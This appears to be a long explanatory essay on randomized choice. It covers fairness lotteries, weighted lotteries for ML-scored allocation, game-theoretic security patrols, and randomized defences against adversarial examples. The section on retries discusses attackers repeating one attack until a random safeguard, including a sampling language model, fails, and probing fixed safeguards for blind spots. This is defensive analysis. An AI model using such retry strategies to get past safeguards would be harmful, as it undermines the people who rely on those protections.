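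Taurek argues that if the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone. If someone told David that five deaths are worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" None of the five would lose more than he would, and nobody suffers the sum of their losses. Taurek then argues that if David may save himself, a third party with no special obligations may save him too. He concludes that there is no duty to save the five, and that someone who cares equally about all six has reason to give them equal chances.

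Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines the step from David's choice to the third party's. He uses a case of Taurek's in which we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The second stranger is permitted to save his own arm instead of the first stranger's life. If we have the same obligations as he does, then we aren't obliged to save the life either. Taurek accepts this conclusion, but Parfit asks whether some difference between us and the owner of the arm could make it false. One obvious difference is that the arm is his. People may give their own losses extra weight, but a bystander who loses nothing has no similar excuse. Neither does a machine that delivers medicine, which also has no friend among the patients.

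In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that when one can save either five people or a sixth, but not all six, the only fair way to choose is to toss a coin. A lottery weighted five to one in favor of the five would give each of them a 5/6 chance of being saved and the sixth person only 1/6, although all six have equal claims. But he concludes that one should save the five without tossing a coin, because saving more people is important enough to override fairness.

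*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes the middle position that numbers count, but that tossing a coin may be right if the groups are close enough in size. Compared with saving the larger group, tossing a fair coin loses, on average, half the difference between the groups. That is 2 lives with five people against one, and 24.5 with fifty against one. With 1,001 against 1,000 the expected loss is half a life, which may seem acceptable for giving a thousand people a chance. The loss is the same with two against one, but many people would find the coin harder to accept there, so the absolute difference can't be all that matters.

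A rule of always saving the larger group can also be fair in advance. If the six people didn't know which of them would need the whole supply, each would have a 5/6 chance of surviving under that rule and only a 1/2 chance with the coin flip, so all six would prefer the rule. This reasoning fails when people can tell which group they will be in. Someone with a rare disease that requires five times the usual dose knows the rule will always go against her.

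### Whether a chance is worth anything

Broome's fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. A patient who loses the draw gets no kidney, just like a patient who was never in it. A 49% chance of a kidney is valuable before the draw, and any patient would pay for it, but afterward it is worth nothing to the loser. If fairness is about who gets what, the lottery seems only to hide the inequality for a few minutes.

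A defender can reply that the chance is a substitute for the good, not a share of it. The chance matters because it let the loser's claim affect how the doctors chose. If the draw had gone the other way, she would have got the kidney. Taurek makes a similar point about the coin when he asks who could complain and on what grounds. This reply is stronger than an appeal to the patient's hopes because it also covers patients who never hear about the draw. But it justifies a lottery only for people whose claims should have affected the choice, so it can't show that every weak claim deserves a chance.

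If a good is available repeatedly, the chooser can do better than a lottery by having the claimants take turns. Two neighbors who both want the first delivery of the day can alternate, so that each actually gets it half the time. Similarly, a schedule gave the delivery agent's operator nearly the same average reward as a coin flip. A lottery is for a good that is available only once, or for claimants who won't be there next time.

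The philosophers Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate. Sharadin (2016) replied to them in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, and Jain and colleagues point out that any way of allocating scarce goods requires someone to decide what to measure. But the difficulty is greater for a weighted lottery than for a ranking, because a ranking needs only the order of the claims, while proportional odds depend on how many times stronger one claim is than another. Suppose two applicants score 60 and 40 on a test, so their odds are three to two. If the examiners take 20 points off every score because the easiest questions were worthless, the order stays the same but the odds become two to one.

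### When a model scores the claims

Hospitals, employers and welfare offices increasingly use machine learning to rank people and give treatment, jobs or benefits to those at the top. Jain and colleagues argue that these institutions should often draw lots instead, because the scores are uncertain and the same people tend to lose repeatedly.

A model estimates a person's claim from features such as age and work history, but people with similar data can have very different outcomes. In a standard American census dataset that Jain and colleagues examined, 95% of people shared all their recorded features with others in both the high-income and the low-income group. Equally accurate models can also make different predictions about the same person. Some people's scores depend on whether one particular stranger was in the training data.

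Uncertainty by itself doesn't justify a lottery. An employer who only wants the best candidates should interview those with the highest estimated chance of being suitable, however rough the estimate. A lottery doesn't reduce the total number of mistakes and will usually add a few, but it spreads them across applicants, so someone the model underrates still has a chance.

This matters more when many organizations use the same model. In 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies reportedly used HireVue, a vendor of automated hiring tools. If such companies rank applicants the same way, they will all reject the same people. Jain and colleagues measure this with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects.

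Jain and colleagues' main remedy is a weighted lottery held in rounds. In each round, a person's chance of winning equals the strength of her claim divided by the total strength of the claims still in the draw, and the winner then drops out. They don't require strict proportionality, only that in every round a stronger claim has better odds than a weaker one and every claim has some chance. They also describe a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots for the rest among people near the cutoff.

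Suppose an employer has two interview slots and four applicants. A model estimates that Ana, Ben, Carla and a fourth applicant have chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of being suitable, and these figures also serve as the strengths of their claims. The claims add up to 2, so Ana has a 0.8/2, or 40%, chance of winning the first round. If Ben wins it, the remaining claims add up to 1.4, and Ana's chance in the second round is 0.8/1.4, or about 57%. In the partial lottery, Ana gets one slot outright, and Ben and Carla draw for the other.

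| | Score | Top two | Weighted lottery | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's chance of an interview | 0.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Ben's chance | 0.6 | 100% | 61% | 60% |
| Carla's chance | 0.4 | 0% | 44% | 40% |
| Dan's chance | 0.2 | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Average share of interviewees who are suitable | | 70% | 58% | 66% |
| Average share of applicants whom three such employers all reject | | 50% | 18% | 32% |

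The full lottery greatly reduces repeated exclusion, but 12 more interviews in every hundred go to unsuitable people. It also doesn't quite achieve Broome's proportions. Ana's claim is four times as strong as Dan's, but she is only about three times as likely to get an interview, because nobody can win two slots. Under the partial lottery, only 4 more interviews in every hundred go to unsuitable people, but Dan never gets an interview.

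The exclusion figures apply when each employer makes its own draw. If all three use the same vendor's software with the same seed, they will pick the same two people. Half of the applicants will then get no interview anywhere, just as they would under the ranking. Employers who share a model therefore need separate seeds.

Whether the same people are repeatedly excluded also depends on what they are competing for. Ana can attend three interviews but accept only one full-time job, so if all three employers offered her a job, two would have to move on to other applicants. A lottery does the most good at the screening stage, where the same few people can take every interview slot.

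In simulations with many distributions of claims, the weighted lottery substantially reduced the exclusion rate. A partial lottery that drew lots for half the places lowered the expected share of good choices by less than five percentage points. When there were more than two decision-makers and claims followed a bell curve, a loss of about 2% was enough to reduce exclusion by more than 20%.

Jain and colleagues also tested their lotteries on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. They imagined an agency that could help a quarter of the people in the data and wanted to reach those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Without a lottery, only about 63% of the people whom the models ranked in the top quarter had been unemployed that long. Allocating half of the places by lottery among people near the cutoff lowered this share by just 0.8 percentage points.

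Another method used disagreement between versions of the same model. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of each model on different random samples of the data. People whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got help automatically. People whom only some versions ranked there entered a lottery, with odds based on how many did. For random forests, allocating places this way meant that 32% were decided by lottery, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. Using a lottery for the same number of places near the cutoff lowered accuracy to 63.7%. A third method, a lottery among people who were unlike most others in the data, lowered accuracy slightly more than a lottery near the cutoff.

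These results show that a lottery can lower accuracy only slightly when the ranking isn't very accurate, but they don't show whether it helps the right people. The records can show who stayed unemployed without help, but not who would have found work with it. A lottery also doesn't correct a biased score. If a model gives an applicant 0.3 when her true claim is 0.6, a weighted lottery still gives her odds based on 0.3. That is better than a ranking that gives her nothing, but fixing the model would help her more.

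Early decisions can also compound. A patient who gets good treatment becomes healthier, and a model that favors long life expectancy may then rank him first for the next treatment. Suppose two people start with claims of 0.51 and 0.49, and each win adds 0.1 to a person's claim. The first person wins every round under a ranking, while a weighted lottery gives the second a 49% chance in the first round and, if she loses, a 45% chance in the next. The lottery makes the gap grow more slowly, but whoever wins early still tends to pull ahead. To stop the compounding, an agency would have to leave past wins out of the score.

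Human judgment varies too. Judges, for example, often disagree about the same case. Jain and colleagues reject this variation as a substitute for a lottery, because it isn't matched to people's claims and social bias often concentrates the bad outcomes on the same groups. They also exclude criminal justice from their proposal. Defendants don't compete for a limited number of acquittals, so a court must judge each case separately, and a random verdict would be unfair however uncertain the evidence.

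A designer could build fairness into an agent's problem by requiring a minimum chance for each claimant. If each of the two patients must have at least a 40% chance of the dose, the agent cannot choose either one with certainty. As with a limit on average harm, the best permitted policy is then random, and it gives the patient who would benefit more a 60% chance.

### Lotteries over harm

The same reasoning seems to apply to burdens. If one of two people must bear a harm, and neither has a stronger claim to be spared, a coin toss gives each an equal chance of escaping it. In the overloaded longboat, everyone was already in danger, and someone had to leave for the rest to live. A lottery among them would have divided a risk they all shared.

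In *The survival lottery*, Harris (1975) imagines two patients who will die without new organs. They propose giving everyone a number. Whenever killing one healthy person for organs could save others, a computer would pick that person at random and doctors would kill them. The scheme would save many lives, and everyone would face the same small risk. Harris considers the objections that killing is worse than letting die and that the chosen person has a right of self-defense.

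The lottery in the scheme is fair, so anyone who rejects the scheme must think that some harms shouldn't be assigned by lottery. The healthy person isn't in danger until the computer picks him, and he has a right to his organs that the patients don't have. Even Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide whether to save fifty people or one, thinks that five strangers who took David's drug by force would be murderers. He would toss the coin only when nobody has a special claim to the drug.

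An automated vehicle that can't avoid a crash may face a similar choice. Suppose the delivery agent drives a van that can't stop in time. It can steer left, toward one pedestrian, or right, toward another, and both are already in the roadway. If the risks are equal, choosing by coin flip treats them equally. Suppose instead that steering left would kill the first pedestrian with probability 10%, and steering right would kill the second with probability 30%.

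| Rule | Risk to the first pedestrian | Risk to the second | Expected deaths in 100 such crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always steer left | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| Steer left three times in four | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5% | 15% | 20 |

The second pedestrian has three times as much at stake, so a lottery weighted by the stakes steers left three times in four, which gives both people the same risk. Compared with always steering left, this lottery increases deaths by 50% and a fair coin doubles them. A completely fair draw can therefore make the policy much less safe. With a difference this large, Broome's answer to the case of the five, that the lives saved matter more than equal chances, seems right here too.

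When the risks are equal, or the sensors can't tell them apart, the van may not need to randomize, because it could brake in a straight line every time. Luck would then usually determine which pedestrian is in its path, as Harsanyi would point out. People nearby also have a better chance of getting out of the way if they can predict where the van will go, and engineers can test a single maneuver more thoroughly than a random choice between two.

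A fixed rule becomes unfair when it depends on who the people are. A van that always steers toward the person most likely to survive would steer toward cyclists with helmets rather than those without. If every van ran the same software, helmeted cyclists would bear the risk in every such crash. The shared hiring model has the same problem, with rejections instead of injuries. The engineers could have the van toss a coin or ignore helmets. Ignoring helmets keeps the van predictable, but either remedy may lead to more deaths, because helmets improve the wearer's chances of survival.

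The van's lottery must also exclude people who were already safe. Someone standing on the pavement is like Harris's healthy donor. Making the pavement a possible outcome of the coin toss would put that person at risk to lower the risk for others. Some people would accept this if it saved many lives, but then the number of lives would justify it, and the fairness of the coin would add nothing.

### When to rule out a draw

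A lottery can be fair only if every possible result is acceptable, as with a random policy under an almost-sure constraint. If a transplant would probably kill one of the patients, the doctors should leave him out of the draw, however strong his need. A hospital that needs one surgeon should draw lots only among applicants who are qualified to operate safely. A draw should never include an option that is worse for everyone than another available option, such as steering without braking when the van could do both.

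Rights and promises should also rule out a lottery. If one patient has already bought the last dose, or the agent has promised it to her, Broome's theory of competing claims doesn't apply between her and a patient who has just asked for it. It also doesn't apply to an innocent defendant, who is entitled to an acquittal whatever happens to anyone else.

Minimum standards are hard to reconcile with the argument that led to weighted lotteries. Broome objected to giving someone no chance merely because his claim was slightly weaker than another's. If a hospital requires at least a 30% chance of survival to enter the draw, it excludes a patient with a 29% chance but admits one with 31%. The partial lottery of Jain and colleagues has the same problem, because it only moves the sharp cutoff further down the ranking.

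The hospital could instead lower the odds gradually toward zero. That works for a standard based on how much a patient would benefit, since a patient just below the line would benefit almost as much as one just above it. It doesn't work for a limit on how much harm a result may cause. If a route is too dangerous for the delivery agent to take at all, giving customers on that route a small chance of delivery means the agent will still sometimes take it.

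## Unpredictability against an adversary

A thief who wants the delivery agent's parcels would try to guess its route, unlike the pedestrians along the way, so the thief's actions would depend on the agent's policy. The argument from averages assumes that the state of the world is independent of how the agent chooses, and that assumption fails here. Icard gives the example of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns the probability of each of a player's moves before moving. A player who favors any move will lose on average, so the best policy is to play each with probability 1/3.

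### One guard and two gates

Suppose a warehouse has two gates and one guard. An attacker can take goods worth 6 through the rich gate or 3 through the poor gate, but takes nothing if he meets the guard. The attacker knows the guard's policy when he picks a gate. If the guard always stands at the rich gate, the attacker uses the poor one and the owner loses 3. If the guard always stands at the poor gate, the owner loses 6.

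Now let the guard stand at the rich gate with probability *p*. An attack there gains 6(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the poor gate gains 3*p*. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the guard does best by making them equal:

6(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3.

An attack on either gate then gains 2 on average. Choosing the right probabilities matters as much as randomizing. If the guard chooses a gate by flipping a fair coin, an attack on the rich gate gains 3 on average, so the owner loses as much as if the guard never left that gate.

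The attacker can also protect himself by randomizing. If he attacks the rich gate with probability 1/3 and the poor gate otherwise, he gains 2 on average wherever the guard stands. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, shows that the two players' best guarantees are equal in any two-player game with finitely many options where one player's gain is the other's loss. This shared amount is called the value of the game. One player can limit its average loss to this value, and the other can guarantee an average gain of at least as much. Either player may have to randomize to do this, and can announce its odds without weakening its guarantee.

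When the attacker's choice doesn't respond to the guard's, the guard should do as a Bayesian would and estimate how likely each attack is. If the attacker will choose the rich gate with a probability above 1/3, the guard should always stand there, and randomizing can't do better. But a clever attacker can follow the same reasoning and go to the other gate. Icard describes a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick who keeps changing his mind because he suspects that the kicker has foreseen each decision. Randomizing protects a player who can't count on outguessing the opponent. Zollman reports that the poker professional Annie Duke once faced Erik Seidel, who adapted faster than she did whenever she changed her play. She beat him after switching to a strategy that limited her worst loss.

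This protection can increase losses against weaker opponents. If a greedy attacker always went for the rich gate, a guard who stood there two thirds of the time would lose 2 on average, while one who always stood there would lose nothing. Zollman also notes that the guarantee holds only in games of pure conflict. In other games, a player who maximizes his own worst-case result can leave both sides worse off.

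### Whose uncertainty matters

In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a traveller must go to either Aleppo or Damascus. An oracle predicts her choice and sends Death to wait for her there. If the oracle is always right, she dies whichever city she picks. If the oracle can foresee that she will toss a coin but not how the coin will land, tossing gives her an even chance of surviving.

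Zollman uses the case to separate the traveller's own uncertainty about where she will go from the oracle's. She gains nothing from being unsure herself. If she could settle on Aleppo without the oracle finding out, that would serve her as well as tossing a coin. She tosses the coin only because she has no other way to stop the oracle from predicting her choice.

A poker player can often be unpredictable without randomizing. He can base his bluffs on the size of an opponent's stack or on how long he has been at the table, and an opponent who doesn't know the rule can't predict them. Such details can replace a coin flip, as the microsecond clock can. But this works only while the rule stays secret, and attackers may obtain an AI agent's code or watch it long enough to work out the rule. If the agent randomizes instead, its designer can assume that the attacker knows the policy and has to protect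 only the random draw.

The draw has to stay hidden until the attacker can no longer use it. If the oracle can read the traveller's mind after the coin lands, the toss doesn't help her and she will want another. Poker players have the same problem with "tells", mannerisms that reveal whether a player is bluffing. In the warehouse, an attacker who sees the day's draw always goes to the unguarded gate. With the guard at the rich gate two thirds of the time, the owner then loses

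2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4,

which is more than the 3 he would lose with a guard who never moved. If the attacker sees the draw on a fraction *f* of days, the average loss is 2 + 2*f*. Randomizing at these odds is therefore worse than fixed guarding once the draw leaks more than half the time.

If a guard's randomized schedule is posted a week ahead, an attacker has a week to find it. A stolen random seed is worse because it may reveal every future draw. Once the day is over, though, the owner can safely publish where the guard stood, because independent draws can't be used to predict later ones.

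### Patrols in the field

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to set up one vehicle checkpoint a day, in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who worked out the sequence knew which roads would have no checkpoint on a given date. In August 2007 the police began to schedule checkpoints with ARMOR, a program that draws them at random, and in November they extended it to dog patrols in the terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR's model as a Stackelberg game, in which the police commit to the odds of each possible schedule and the attacker then responds. The model assumes that the attacker has watched long enough to know the odds but doesn't know which schedule was drawn that day. It gives each target its own value and allows for several types of attacker, such as terrorists and drug smugglers, each with an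 estimated probability.

The police and their attackers may not want exactly opposite things, so the police can sometimes benefit from announcing their odds. In a small example from Pita and colleagues, the first player earns 2 if both players move at the same time. If she commits beforehand to choosing her move with a fair coin, the other player switches to a move that is better for the first player, who then earns 3.5 on average.

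Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) assessed ARMOR, the airport system, in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. Two of the paper's four authors had helped build it. By the model's own measure, three dogs on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six dogs assigned to terminals with equal odds. In a laboratory game, people paid to steal pirates' treasure did less damage against ARMOR's schedules than against equal-odds schedules in every condition tested. Both comparisons are between random schedules, so they are evidence for choosing the odds well, not for randomizing itself. They also depend on security experts' estimates of the harm each attack would do. Quadrupling the harm from successful attacks left the schedule unchanged with one or three checkpoints and altered it slightly with two, but Taylor and colleagues warn that other changes could alter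 it completely.

Evidence from the airport itself is weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints turned up firearms, but nobody knows how many weapons got past, and nobody can count the attacks that the patrols deterred. Taylor and colleagues call the record encouraging but not conclusive. Switching the system on and off on different days would give a cleaner comparison, but they consider that impractical at best and unethical at worst.

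Fare evasion is easier to study because it is common. In MIRI's interview *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, Tambe, the leader of the ARMOR project, describes a 21-day trial on the Los Angeles metro. Patrols scheduled by a game-theoretic program caught significantly more fare evaders than patrols scheduled with equal odds and adjusted by people on the spot. Tambe also reports that mock attackers working for the US Coast Guard found its patrols a stronger deterrent after it adopted game-theoretic scheduling. Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reported that all of his team's systems were still in use, including the Coast Guard's in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston.

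*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The trial randomly assigned police stations to set up checkpoints at the best location every time, rotate them randomly among three good locations, or run no campaign. Rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Police at the fixed sites also caught fewer drunk drivers as the weeks passed, which suggests that drivers had learned to avoid those sites. The rotating checkpoints also covered more roads, so the trial doesn't show how much of their effect came from being unpredictable.

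The best schedule also depends on what drivers believe. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of learning to their data. Given drivers' initial beliefs, the best campaign would last 100 days and persuade them that the police were checking every road. If drivers had already known how the police operated, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road. Police may also do best to concentrate on one spot if offenders are slow to notice.

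Offenders can learn from inspections both when inspectors come and how they check. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) studied Chile's September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. They varied how often inspectors visited market stalls and how predictable the visits were, and sent researchers posing as shoppers to try to buy the fish. Predictable visits became less effective as vendors moved their sales to other days. Frequent visits were also less effective than rarer ones, because each visit showed vendors what the inspectors failed to check. Many vendors hid their hake and kept selling it. An unpredictable timetable can't prevent this, because the vendors were exploiting a weakness in how inspectors checked the stalls.

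### When the attacker can try again

An attacker whom the airport police catch can't try again the next morning. Suppose instead that the warehouse guard only turns intruders away, and that the attacker can return as often as he likes until he gets in once. If the guard stands at the rich gate two thirds of the time, an attacker who keeps trying that gate has an 87% chance of getting in within five tries, which gives the owner an average loss of 5.2. With unlimited tries the average loss approaches 6, because any fixed chance that the rich gate is unguarded eventually lets the attacker in. If the guard never leaves the rich gate, the owner loses only 3.

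The same arithmetic applies to a safeguard that screens requests. If it fails independently with probability 1% on each try, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A fixed safeguard may also fail on 1% of attacks, but it gives the same answer each time someone repeats an attack.

| Tries of one attack | Random safeguard fails at least once | Fixed safeguard fails at least once | Average number of failures with either |
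|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 1 |
| 300 | 95% | 1% | 3 |

An attacker can repeat the same attack until a randomized safeguard fails, without knowing how the safeguard works. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. Language models that sample their answers raise the same concern, so a developer should judge a safeguard by how often it fails over as many attempts as a user can make.

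The fixed safeguard has this advantage only when an attacker repeats the same attack. An attacker who tries 300 different attacks, each with an independent 1% chance of hitting a blind spot, also has a 95% chance of finding one.

### Randomized defences in machine learning

Much of the evidence on random safeguards comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers hoped that adding randomness to a classifier would make it harder to fool. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) modelled the problem as a zero-sum game between attacker and classifier, and proved that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one does better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their defence labelled 55% of images correctly under strong attack, compared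 with 42% for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images.

Other results soon weakened the case for randomized defences. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, noted that defences that pick one of several classifiers at random for each image had proved more vulnerable than first claimed. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, studied defences that change each image at random before classifying it, for instance by rotating it. Earlier researchers had broken five such defences with attacks designed to cope with randomness. Gao and colleagues found that ordinary attacks, designed for deterministic classifiers, succeeded at least 96% of the time against each of the five, because the defences had too little randomness to hinder them.

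Adding more randomness makes the classifier worse at its job, and repairing the damage removes the protection. Gao and colleagues prove this in a simple model. Each input is a number from one of two classes, centered on −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1 to every input. Suppose that this number also has a standard deviation of 1, and that the attacker can shift an input by 0.5 toward the wrong class. Their formulas then give these results:

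| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Correct with and without an attack | Share of correct answers that survive an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random noise added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained for it | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Majority vote over many noisy copies | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The noisy classifier gets fewer inputs right under attack than the undefended one. It seems more robust in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, because it has fewer correct answers to lose. Retraining recovers some accuracy but gives up some of the apparent robustness. Taking a majority vote recovers the rest of the accuracy, but the result is the original classifier again. Tests on real images showed the same trade-off between robustness and learning to ignore the noise.

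Lucas and colleagues tested whether defences that work depend on randomness. They fixed the random seed in three of them, so that each used the same noise every time. The first, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. With five or more copies, the fixed version was as robust as the random one to a standard attack by someone who knows the model's inner workings. When the attacker could resubmit an image many times, the random version did worse, even with the 100 copies its designers had recommended. The second defence behaved almost identically with fixed and random noise.

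The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and uses an image-generating model to clean it up. Under attack, it labelled 88% of images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise, so randomness did help. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and using three matched the result with fresh noise. A designer could therefore keep nearly all of the benefit while giving a persistent attacker at most three different answers to the same image.

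Randomness can also make a defence look stronger than it is. An attack may fail in a test only because of an unlucky random draw, and a complicated random defence can look strong simply because nobody has yet designed the right test. One defence that combined 25 kinds of random transformation lasted three years before researchers broke it. With a deterministic classifier, evaluators can systematically search the images close to a given one, and any error they find will recur when they check it. Lucas and colleagues conclude that defences should avoid randomness where possible if attackers may know how the model works. They accept that randomness can help against attackers who can only submit queries, and that it makes some guarantees easier to prove.

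### When a fixed classifier is enough

Later theory has shown that whether randomization helps depends on the number of possible labels. Heredia et al. (2023) prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that when there are two labels, for any randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well.

Suppose a random classifier calls an image *x* a stop sign with probability *h(x)*. This is equivalent to drawing a threshold *t* evenly between 0 and 1 and saying "stop sign" whenever *h(x)* is above *t*. An attacker who wants the classifier to miss a real stop sign should use the altered image with the lowest *h*, whatever the threshold, so seeing the draw wouldn't help him. The random classifier's error rate under attack is therefore the average of the error rates for the separate thresholds, and at least one fixed threshold does at least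 as well as that average. At the warehouse, by contrast, the attacker's best gate depends on where the guard is.

The deterministic replacement may not belong to the family of classifiers the designer started with, so a random mixture can still beat every classifier it draws from. Heredia et al. describe which larger families are sufficient to contain the replacement for common kinds of random classifier.

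With three labels, choosing at random can lower a classifier's error rate under attack. Suppose an attacker can alter photos of a cat, a dog and a fox so that any two of them become the same blurred image, giving three blurred images in all. A deterministic classifier must give each blurred image one label. If it labels both of the cat's blurred images "cat", the attacker can make it mislabel the dog and the fox. It can protect at most one of the three photos, so its error rate under attack is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two possible labels by a fair coin toss is wrong half the time on each photo. This improvement requires that the attacker can't see the toss and has only one try. With two tries and a fresh toss each time, the attacker gets at least one error 75% of the time.

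*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) uses graph theory to study such conflicts. It identifies three conditions that the data must meet for randomizing to reduce errors, and constructs cases where the reduction is large. Ordinary photo datasets may not meet those conditions.

A designer can make a good random classifier deterministic. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a method that draws several sets of random numbers in advance, runs the classifier with each set, and takes a majority vote. The same image then always gets the same label, which the paper describes as desirable for critical decisions. With enough sets, an image that the random classifier labelled correctly 70% of the time will almost certainly get the right label every time, but one that it labelled correctly 40% of the time may get the wrong label every time.

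### Retries, feedback and the cost of one failure

A random safeguard works well against an attacker who has only one chance or who faces serious consequences for failing. The airport's patrols rely on this, since a failed attempt can end in arrest. Where attackers can retry without penalty, the defender can try to limit the number of attempts. Allowing each user five tries keeps the 1% safeguard's total chance of failing at about 5%, provided that the user can't open new accounts. The defender can also randomize once per day for each request and reuse the result. Repeating a request 300 times in one day then has a total success chance of 1%, and the attacker needs 300 days to reach 95%.

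An attacker who can vary his attacks and see which ones work can search a fixed safeguard for a blind spot, use it until it is closed, and tell others about it. Randomizing the safeguard makes each result less informative, because a success may not happen again and a failure may have been bad luck. This helps less against an attacker who needs only one success, since he doesn't need a method that works reliably. An attacker who can't tell whether an attempt succeeded, such as someone who submits fake reviews and never learns which ones count, has less to learn from but also less reason to stop.

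The choice between a random and a fixed safeguard can depend on how much harm a single failure does. If one attack is repeated 300 times, both safeguards fail three times on average. The random one almost always fails a few times, while the fixed one has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing every time. The operator of a spam filter may prefer the random one, because three unwanted messages are a minor nuisance, but 300 copies of the same message may be enough to make a fraud profitable. If the safeguard protects a password, the operator should prefer the fixed one, because the first failure does all the damage.

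## Testing and verifying a policy that acts at random

An attacker can beat a random safeguard by repeating one attack until it works. A tester who can only watch an agent also has to repeat the same test, because the agent may act differently each time it faces the same situation. But a tester who knows the probability of each action the agent might take, and has a good model of its surroundings, can calculate how often it will fail without running it.

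### Calculating the failure rate

The policy's odds, combined with the model's probabilities for what follows each action, give the probability of moving from any state *s* to any other:

*T*(*s, s′*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) · *P*(*s′* | *s, a*).

Fixing the policy in a Markov decision process produces a Markov chain, a process with no choices left in it. Teichteil-Königsbuch notes in *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that this is true for both deterministic and random policies.

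Take the delivery problem with weather, where the fast route causes an incident with probability 0.1 when it is dry and 0.5 when it is wet. Suppose the agent always goes fast on dry trips and chooses its route by a fair coin in the rain. A wet trip therefore ends in an incident with probability 0.25. From one trip to the next, the weather stays the same with probability 0.8. The chain has three states: dry, wet and incident. If *F*ₙ is the probability of at least one incident in the next *n* trips, then

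*F*ₙ(dry) = 0.10 + 0.72 · *F*ₙ₋₁(dry) + 0.18 · *F*ₙ₋₁(wet),

*F*ₙ(wet) = 0.25 + 0.15 · *F*ₙ₋₁(dry) + 0.60 · *F*ₙ₋₁(wet),

with *F*₀ = 0. The figure 0.72, for example, is the 0.9 chance that a dry trip goes well times the 0.8 chance that the next trip is dry too. Over three trips, the risk is 33% if the first is dry and 53% if it is wet. If the agent went fast in the rain only one time in five, every trip would carry a 10% risk and three trips would carry 27%, whatever the weather.

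Probabilistic model checking automates this calculation for much larger systems. The designer uses a formal logic to write a requirement about whole runs, and a program computes whether the chain meets it. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, the designers of a nuclear plant want the probability that one reactor fails within a given time, while two others are still working, to stay below one in a billion. Testing could not establish that, since it would take about three billion runs without such a failure.

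Randomizing can make an agent easier to check. If a randomized policy depends only on the current state, the Markov chain used to check it needs no more states than the model has. If a deterministic agent instead chooses actions based on its record of past incidents, the chain needs a separate state for every record the agent might hold.

The answer is only as accurate as the model and the stated odds. If the agent goes fast on 60% of wet trips instead of the stated 50%, its risk over three trips that start in the rain is 60%, not 53%.

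### Several requirements at once

Model checking can also show that no deterministic policy meets a set of requirements. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two goals and three actions. The first action reaches only goal 1, with probability 0.6. The second reaches only goal 2, with probability 0.8. The third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. Suppose a designer requires a probability of at least 0.55 for goal 1 and 0.25 for goal 2. No single action meets both requirements, but choosing between the first and third with a fair coin meets them exactly.

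Etessami and colleagues prove that a randomized policy without memory always suffices when the goals only require the agent to reach certain states. Requirements about the order of events may also require memory. Their algorithm determines whether any policy meets all the requirements and produces one if it exists, in time that grows polynomially with the number of states.

As with a limit on average harm, deterministic policies reach the corners of the achievable region, and mixtures of them reach the rest. But the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, so a designer may be unable to list every deterministic policy worth mixing, even though the algorithm finds a suitable mixture quickly.

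Teichteil-Königsbuch wants designers to include their safety requirements from the start. Otherwise they optimize a policy, check it, and adjust the model by guesswork whenever the check fails. His method searches for the randomized policy with the highest reward among those that meet the requirements. It solves a series of linear programs because it discounts future rewards but not failure probabilities.

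### What a clean record proves

Testers who lack such a model have to count failures. If an agent fails with probability *x* on each run, independently of other runs, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this equal to a small number α to find the highest failure rate that *n* clean runs leave plausible:

*x* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

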